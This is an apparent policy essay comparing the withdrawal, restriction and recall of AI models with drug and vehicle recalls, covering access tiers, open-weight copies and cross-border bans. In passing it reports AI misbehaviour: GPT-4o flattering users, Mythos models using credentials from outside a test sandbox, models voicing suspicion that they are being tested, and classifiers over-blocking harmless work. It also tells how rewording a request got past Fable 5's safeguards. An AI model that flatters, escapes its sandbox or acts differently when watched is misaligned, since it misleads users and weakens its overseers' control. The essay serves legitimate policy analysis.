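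Limits on a drug mainly protect the person who takes it, who usually has good reason to cooperate. But many limits on a model protect other people from its user, who may lie about the purpose of a request. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary company whose filters no longer stop attackers. The company considers letting only approved customers use the model, but concludes that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it removes the model altogether.

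A cap on requests works better in another of their scenarios, where automated agents built on a model run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company cuts the number of requests each customer can make per hour, but exempts customers such as emergency services. The cap helps because the campaign depends on making many requests. It would do little against someone who needed only one design for a pathogen.

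Developers have an advantage over drug makers because they can impose a limit on every user at once, and some limits can take effect automatically. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild steps such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. Staff learn to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms, and a needless shutdown harms everyone.

### Weaker answers and vetted users

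By late 2026 the leading developers were using several of these steps. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, it set the model's safeguard classifiers to look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. If a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. But a biologist would have seen the notice far more often than a novelist, because Anthropic at first diverted most requests about biology and chemistry.

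Drug law has no close equivalent to this arrangement, which resembles a pharmacist automatically supplying a milder drug whenever a prescription looks suspicious. Users get more from a weaker answer than from a refusal, and the danger is limited to what the weaker model can do. But the weaker model can sometimes do much the same thing. In June, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. Diverting such a request therefore reduces the danger only if Opus 4.8's own safeguards are effective.

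People who need the full abilities can apply for them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a programme, launched in October 2026, with three tiers of access for security professionals. Each tier includes Mythos 5.1, the successor to the less restricted version of the June model. A Korean forum summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), explains that users in higher tiers meet fewer blocks but must pass more identity and security checks. Even users in the lowest tier must adopt phishing-resistant login methods by 15 December. This requirement addresses the risk of stolen accounts, which O'Brien and colleagues had foreseen.

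OpenAI applied similar limits to GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI at first offered the advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to other defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

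Both companies also monitor use. OpenAI runs classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. Like the Tysabri registry, these records can show how common a problem is.

### What the restrictions cost

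Classifiers block harmless work because a defender and an attacker may type the same words. *Total Recall*, a commentary by the business research firm Forrester, cites the June bypass of Fable 5 as an example. The security expert Katie Moussouris said the safeguards blocked a request to review code for security issues, but a request to "fix this code" eventually worked. A classifier strict enough to block the second request would also block many programmers who only want their code fixed.

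Anthropic has reduced these errors since June, according to its own figures. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent in testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version, Fable 5.1, had 60 per cent fewer false positives in cybersecurity. In November, Fable 5.2 had about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 across all subjects, according to Anthropic figures reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

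A fall in blocked requests can mean that the classifiers have become more accurate, or that the developer now allows more. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer requests partly because Anthropic began letting the public use it to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. Finding flaws was most of what the June bypass had made possible. The public has seen no outside assessment of the change, though Anthropic may be right that finding flaws is routine defensive work.

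Security teams have had the same problem with other developers' models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted partners that refuses less often. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* notes that the model can develop chains of exploits. OpenAI therefore has to vet partners carefully.

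Vetting favours large organisations. In Anthropic's programme, individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier, but only organisations can get the access needed for simulated attacks. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's testers include the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It also reports that OpenAI sees sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue, which gives the company a reason to approve applicants who would be good customers. When the FDA restricts a drug, the law forbids it from unduly burdening patients' access, but nobody has set a comparable test for access to AI models.

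Anthropic has tried to reach some of the people its vetting excludes. In October, it began offering free security scans to open-source projects, whose volunteers maintain much of the world's shared software (Anthropic, 2026). Help Net Security reports that business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without passing the vetting, through a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. This limits what the model can be used for rather than who can use it, which is probably fairer where it works.

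Users should at least know when a restriction applies to them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also limited the model's help with developing frontier AI models, but did not tell users. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. A pharmacy that dispensed weaker tablets under the usual label would mislead the patients who received them, however few they were. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic later apologised and made the restriction visible.

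### Reversing an update

A developer can also repair a model for everyone by changing it. In April 2025 OpenAI did this by undoing a change it had just made. It had updated GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

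| Date in April 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 – Friday 25 | OpenAI releases the update |
| Saturday 26 – Sunday 27 | It monitors early use and concludes that the behaviour is wrong |
| Late Sunday 27 | It changes the standing instructions that the model receives, as a quick partial fix |
| Monday 28 | It starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's flattery. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It then tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That trial could hardly have caught the problem, because flattery tends to improve the ratings that were supposed to reveal a bad model. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off",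 but the company released the update because the figures looked good.

Restoring an old version is the safest kind of software repair, since people have already used that version and know its faults, but it works only if the old version lacks the problem. Anthropic could not have repaired Fable 5 this way in June, because it had no earlier version to restore. The company had to build a new classifier, which needed its own tests.

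### Who should check the repair

OpenAI itself found that GPT-4o was flattering users, chose the repair and decided that it had worked. This was tolerable because millions of users could judge for themselves whether the flattery had stopped, but they cannot judge whether a classifier stops cyberattacks. Tesla's recall of Autopilot also showed that crashes can continue after nearly every car has received an update.

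An outside body therefore needs enough access to test a repair properly. For Fable 5 that body was CAISI, though only Anthropic has reported CAISI's conclusion. Outside experts could also work inside the company. appdated's *Transparenz versus Geschäftsgeheimnisse*, a German report, describes an agreement under which six METR employees work at Anthropic with access similar to that of its staff. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about incidents or risks, though it can request redactions for stated reasons.

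That agreement would make METR much better placed than an ordinary outside tester to check a repair. But METR's staff cannot see confidential customer data, which they may need to tell whether a repair works in ordinary use. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators and decides how much access each gets. A regulator that had ordered a repair should appoint the evaluator itself and publish the result.

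The evaluator should test variations on the original fault as well as the exact technique that exposed it, and count how many harmless requests the repair blocks. It should then check the repair again after some weeks of use. NHTSA does this when it opens a recall query, but a hosted model produces so many conversations that the second check could come much sooner than it did for Waymo's school bus repair.

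### GPT-4o and its users

Users can also resist the withdrawal of a model, as they did with GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) reports that thousands of users protested online and that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within five days. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. More than 20,000 people signed a petition against the removal, but OpenAI kept to the date.

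*OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on any given day. Clubic points out that 0.1 per cent of 800 million users is 800,000 people. OpenAI was also facing several wrongful death lawsuits, and in some of them the person who died had discussed suicide plans with GPT-4o at length. Outsiders cannot tell whether the lawsuits influenced the decision, because a commercial retirement requires no finding about safety.

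Some users had lost a working tool and months of work adapting their instructions to it, while others had lost something closer to a friend. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the August protest. More than a third of the users treated GPT-4o as more than a tool, and over a fifth called it a companion, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. These people had chosen to protest, so their posts, like the patients' letters about Lotronex, are weak evidence about users in general.

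Users' attachment to a model is hard for a regulator to interpret. It may show that the model helped lonely people, that its flattery made them dependent on it, or both, even in the same user. In either case, withdrawing the model suddenly can hurt them. Doctors gradually reduce the dose of some drugs because stopping at once would harm the patient, even when the patient would be better off without the drug. The same reasoning supports gradually phasing out a model that people are attached to, but it doesn't entitle them to keep it forever.

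### When businesses and security teams lose a model

Forrester judged that the June shutdown of Fable 5 probably did little damage to large companies, because the model had been out for only three days and few had built it into their products. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about two earlier chatbots. Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, so hardly anyone had come to rely on them. A model that has been on sale for two years would be much harder to remove, and the developer would be under more pressure to leave it running.

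Even a short interruption can matter to security teams. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some participants in Anthropic's pilot programme found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. At the average rate, a 19-day shutdown that stopped all of that work would have delayed about 20,000 findings. This gives only a rough idea of the loss, because the participants counted the flaws themselves and Anthropic has not said how many were serious or how many have been repaired.

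Forrester advises companies to list every process and supplier that depends on a particular model, and test a replacement before they need one. A replacement may respond differently to the same instructions, so switching can mean rewriting software. Forrester notes that Anthropic might have kept Fable 5 available to Americans in June if it had known its users' nationality. But collecting citizenship records from every customer would be intrusive, and customers and resellers would have to enforce the restriction too.

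O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree in advance with customers such as hospitals and power companies on a replacement, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also want contracts to allow for emergency restrictions, because a developer that has promised near-constant service may restore a dangerous model too early. They suggest developers could share some of the losses through a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do, because a cautious company may otherwise lose its customers to a rival that keeps a similar model running.

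### Ending supply in an orderly way

When there is no emergency, product law often gives users time to adjust. American makers of drugs for life-threatening or debilitating conditions must normally tell the FDA six months before they permanently stop production. When an EU country withdraws a pesticide for reasons unrelated to health or the environment, it can allow up to six months for further sales and another year for using up stocks. When the US government suspended phenformin, it arranged a limited supply for the few patients who still needed it.

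OpenAI gave ChatGPT users no notice before withdrawing GPT-4o in August 2025, and 15 days' notice when it withdrew the model again the following January. Businesses that use GPT-4o through their own software have had longer. They were due to lose the oldest version on 23 October 2026, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), and the rest on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). It makes sense to give businesses more time to rewrite software, but 15 days is short for someone who talks to the model every day.

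A hosted model has no remaining stock to use up, so the nearest equivalent would be to close it to new customers and let existing ones keep using it for a fixed period. A developer can also keep the model available to a short list of approved users who have no alternative. Deciding who belongs on the list is hard, because nobody has a role for AI models like that of a doctor, who can certify that a patient has tried the other treatments. An emergency service whose replacement system has failed has a strong case, more so than a company that never tested a replacement.

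Advance notice can also be dangerous. If a developer announced that a model capable of serious cyberattacks would close in 30 days, attackers would hurry to use it, and rivals might collect as many of its answers as they could to train their own models, a practice called distillation. In that case, the developer should block the dangerous function at once and phase out the rest of the model more slowly. Few drugs can be split this way, because a tablet's benefit and its side effects come from the same ingredient.

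### What return requires

A withdrawn model can come back only if someone has kept its weights. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to keep those models available to customers. Keeping the weights lets a developer reverse a mistaken withdrawal and lets researchers study the fault. However, someone could steal the stored weights, so a dangerous model needs good security even when nobody is using it.

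Some supporters of GPT-4o want OpenAI to publish its weights, 量子位 reports. One of them proposed this as a way to preserve the model without requiring OpenAI to run it. That might be a reasonable compromise for a model retired on commercial grounds, but it would defeat the purpose of withdrawing a dangerous model, because nobody could recall the copies.

To restore the product people used, a developer needs the model's standing instructions, its classifiers and the software around it, as well as its weights. National Herald reported that when GPT-4o left ChatGPT, critics complained that the version still available to developers lacked the conversational depth of the ChatGPT version. A regulator that allows a model to return should therefore approve a specific version together with its safeguards.

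The developer also needs to know what it must do before a withdrawn model can return. GPT-4o returned in August 2025 because customers were angry, and OpenAI had no published condition to meet. O'Brien and colleagues include a ban on redeployment until an independent review approves it, and they want an "extremely high bar" for a model that has proved capable of catastrophe, but they don't specify the requirements. A useful condition would state the fault, the test and the result needed to pass.

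One of Anthropic's tests shows what such a condition could look like. The company ran more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. If a regulator had suspended Mythos 5 over this behaviour, it could have set a maximum of, say, 5 per cent, which only Mythos 5.2 would have met.

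Passing would still not prove that the model was safe in ordinary use. Among recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 most often voiced suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A model might stay within a sandbox's limits only when its inputs look like a test. The regulator could therefore let the model return in stages, starting with approved users whose activity the developer monitors closely. It should also decide beforehand which results would end the trial, so that the developer does not have to make that choice after its customers have come back.

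## What if copies or close substitutes of a withdrawn model remain in use?

A developer can suspend a model or bring it back in stages only while it controls every copy, and it loses that control when it releases the weights. Even if the model is hosted, other products may do nearly the same work, so withdrawing it can lead users to switch without making anyone safer.

### What an order can and cannot reach

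Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter, because every request went through servers that it or its partners controlled. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI could undo its update to GPT-4o but not its release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone.

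Anyone with a copy can also change it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that users can remove the safety mechanisms, compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, build it into an agent and pass on the result without the developer's knowledge. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have trained specifically to disable safeguards. An order that names one model may not clearly cover these versions, which often have new names and come from several countries.

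An order could still do a good deal by requiring the developer to take down the official download, hosting sites to delete the files, cloud companies to stop running the model for customers, and businesses to remove it from their products. These steps matter most for the largest models, because most people need a hosting company to use one, and regulators can find those companies. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has at least two trillion parameters, or weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. At one byte each, they would fill about two terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory.

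Smaller models soon weaken this advantage. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports in its collection of findings *Open-weight models* that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the frontier's performance within a year.

The order would not reach private copies or hosts in countries that ignored it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes ways to trace a variant to the model it descends from, and watermarks that identify a copy even after someone has altered it. These methods could help a hosting site screen uploads for modified versions, but they would not find a file on a private computer because someone has to examine the copy first.

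The people who obeyed the order would also mostly be those with no harmful plans. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agent. If such a model were banned, a company like Hugging Face would stop using it while a criminal group kept its copy.

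### Is AI harder to recall than a drug?

Fast Company's *You can't recall AI like a defective drug* argues that drug regulation works because drugs are physical and spread slowly enough for officials to control them, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights and send them abroad. Recalls are less complete than this suggests. Owners of a quarter to a third of recalled American cars never bring them in for repair, and the makers of the drug Makena had already shipped some of their stock when the FDA withdrew approval.

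The bigger difference is that a single copy of a model missed by a recall can supply any number of new users. Owners eventually scrap old cars and patients use up old tablets, so the danger from those products shrinks even if the recall stalls. A recall that reached 99.9 per cent of a drug's units would remove roughly 99.9 per cent of the danger. But if a million people had downloaded a model and 99.9 per cent of them deleted it, a thousand would still have it, and any of them could post it online again.

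Contrary to the headline, developers can recall a hosted model, and a shutdown is more complete than any drug recall. Fast Company objects that rivals can copy a hosted model's abilities through distillation, and cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese developers had used 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. But distillation produces a different model that imitates the original, and a shutdown stops further distillation. The disclosure is better evidence that substitutes will appear than that hosted models can't be recalled.

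For open-weight models, then, the most important decision comes before release. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still keep the weights private.

### Substitutes from rival companies

Users of a withdrawn model may be able to switch to a competitor's model without waiting for an open-weight copy. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Four models that Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released between February and April 2026 scored between 155.1 and 156.6, each with an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. If a regulator had withdrawn one of these models, its users could have moved to another with little loss of general ability.

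Whether the danger would have moved with them depends on the reason for the withdrawal. If one model's safeguards had failed, a rival with sound safeguards would be a safer substitute. If the danger came from an ability that the rivals shared, the withdrawn model would have added little risk beyond theirs. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government bodies that test AI models, reports that four publicly released closed models had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The most capable succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary attacker would have found those models harder to use.

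### How much time would a withdrawal buy?

If no hosted rival has the dangerous ability, withdrawal removes access to it until an open-weight model acquires it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only cyber abilities, found that on short tasks GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched one released just under seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October Epoch AI put the cyber gap at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

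The time that a withdrawal buys is this lag minus the time the model has already been on sale.

| Time on sale before withdrawal | Time bought if the lag is 4 months | Time bought if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, as with Fable 5 | About 4 months | About 7 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months | None | 1 month |
| 12 months | None | None |

If the government had kept Fable 5 offline permanently from June 2026, open-weight models might have matched it between October 2026 and January 2027. A regulator that waited for evidence like the laboratory trial of novices, which took more than a year to set up, would act too late for a withdrawal to delay access to similar capabilities.

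The lag may be longer than these estimates for the abilities that matter most. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. UK AISI warns that its figures do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3 also fell well short of the leaders when AISI and CAISI tested it in July. The most serious kind of software break-in lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this in 41 attempts, whereas the best closed models managed it in about 20. A model can trail the frontier and still be dangerous, however. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had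 received the fixes.

AISI regards the gap as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses. A complete shutdown would take the model away from those defenders too. Restricting a model to vetted defenders, as the government did when it let Mythos 5 return first, therefore makes better use of a gap of a few months than withdrawing the model from everyone.

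### Bextra, Celebrex and the wider class

The FDA faced the problem of substitutes in 2005, after Merck withdrew Vioxx. Pfizer sold two related painkillers, Celebrex and Bextra. American pharmacies filled 23.8 million prescriptions for Celebrex and nearly 12.9 million for Bextra in 2004, according to The Washington Times (2005). Patients could also choose from about 20 other drugs in the same family, including ibuprofen and naproxen.

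In April 2005 Pfizer agreed to suspend sales of Bextra at the FDA's request, while Celebrex stayed on sale with a boxed warning. The FDA also asked the makers of all prescription drugs in the same family to add a boxed warning about heart risk and bleeding.

In *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, two senior FDA officials, Jenkins and Seligman (2005), agreed with the agency's advisers that Vioxx, Celebrex and Bextra all raised the risk of heart problems, but they could not rank the three by risk. In one long trial, the risk on Celebrex was 2.5 times as high as on placebo at one dose and 3.4 times as high at double that dose. In a nearly identical trial, it was only 1.1 times as high.

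The officials also could not show that the newer drugs were worse than the older ones. Large trials comparing newer drugs with ibuprofen and diclofenac, two older painkillers, had found no clear difference, and almost none of the older drugs had been tested against placebo in a long trial. Decades of use did not prove the older drugs safe, because doctors could have missed a risk, as they had with Vioxx. Jenkins and Seligman therefore treated the heart risk as common to the whole family until better trials showed otherwise. They exempted aspirin, which trials had shown to protect the hearts of some patients.

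The officials assumed that every drug carried the heart risk, so they compared the drugs on their other risks and benefits. Bextra appeared to cause life-threatening skin reactions more often than the most closely related drugs. The FDA had received seven reports of deaths, and nobody could predict which patients would react. No study had shown that Bextra had any advantage to offset this risk. Jenkins and Seligman wrote that the heart risk alone would not have justified withdrawing Bextra. But they favoured keeping Toradol, which had its own boxed warning, because it was the only injectable painkiller in the family.

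The FDA's advisers had voted 31 to 1 to keep Celebrex on the market and 17 to 13, with two abstentions, to keep Bextra. On Bextra, the agency went against the narrow majority. Others thought it had done too little. In *Bextra Ban a Good Step, But FDA Should Pull Celebrex Too* (Wolfe, 2005), the director of the Health Research Group, which had petitioned against phenformin, called it reckless to leave Celebrex on sale. The evidence of heart risk from long trials was indeed stronger for Celebrex, since Bextra had no such trials. But removing Celebrex would have protected patients' hearts only if they had switched to something safer, and nobody knew whether the older drugs were safer. The FDA's decision had the same weakness, because the agency lacked the data to tell the drugs' risks apart and so assumed they were equal.

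Applied to AI, this approach would separate a fault in one model from a danger that several share. A safeguard that fails in only one model is like Bextra's skin reactions, and can justify withdrawing that model alone. Restrictions should cover all the leading models if they share an ability that poses a common danger, as the heart risk did. The condition for return could also differ. Pfizer would have had to show a "unique" benefit to bring Bextra back, according to Pink Sheet's *Bextra Withdrawn At FDA’s Request; Pfizer Holds Out Hope For Return*, whereas a developer could repair its safeguard.

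### When training compute defines the class

An international compute cap would define the class of models by the computation used to train them. A plausible definition can mislead, as the case of the painkillers shows. Some researchers had suggested that the heart risk came from blocking COX-2 more selectively than the older drugs did. Jenkins and Seligman found that the trials did not clearly support this, so the warning covered the older drugs too.

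Figures from Epoch AI show how far training compute and capability can diverge among real models.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

A rule that withdrew every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would remove GPT-4 but leave DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far more capable. It would also remove Grok 4 but leave Kimi K2.5, which scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with roughly a ninetieth of the estimated compute. The ECI itself measures general ability rather than harm.

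To judge a whole class of models, a regulator would need tests showing the same dangerous ability in several of them, and a reason to expect it in the untested ones. The regulator should also let a developer prove that its model is an exception, as the trials did for aspirin. It could still use compute to help decide which models to test first.

In October 2026, China proposed a broader definition in its draft export controls on AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds of 10^26 FLOP, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. A ranking can catch an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. But a model would drop out of the top ten when enough others overtook it, even though it would be no less dangerous.

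### Withdrawal across borders

When regulators disagree about a drug, as they did over Avandia, each country's decision still determines what most patients there can take. A ban on an AI model protects a country less, because an attacker can use the model from abroad. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. A ban in any one of those countries would not have stopped the attacks on organisations there.

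The country where a developer is based has the most power over a hosted model. The June order took Fable 5 offline worldwide because Anthropic is American, whereas a withdrawal under the EU AI Act would apply only in the EU. With open-weight models, the home country loses most of that power once the weights are released. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after release, but only at the right chokepoints.

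China's draft rules mainly concern its developers' future releases. They would restrict the export of advanced models' weights but exempt open-source technology already in the public domain, according to The Straits Times. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies had to register exports of the listed technologies from 16 October while the government considered the final rules. Developers were already becoming more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights and that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release. If others do the same, open-weight models may fall further behind and take longer to match an American model that has been withdrawn.

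The United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases. These keep a model out of federal offices but leave it available to everyone else.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the management of open-weight risks an "area of mutual interest", because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them. States could act on that interest by adapting the European referral procedure for drugs, in which one decision applies to every member state concerned. An AI agreement could require hosting companies in all participating countries to remove the same model and its known variants. That would make the model much harder to find and to run at scale, but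 people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies.
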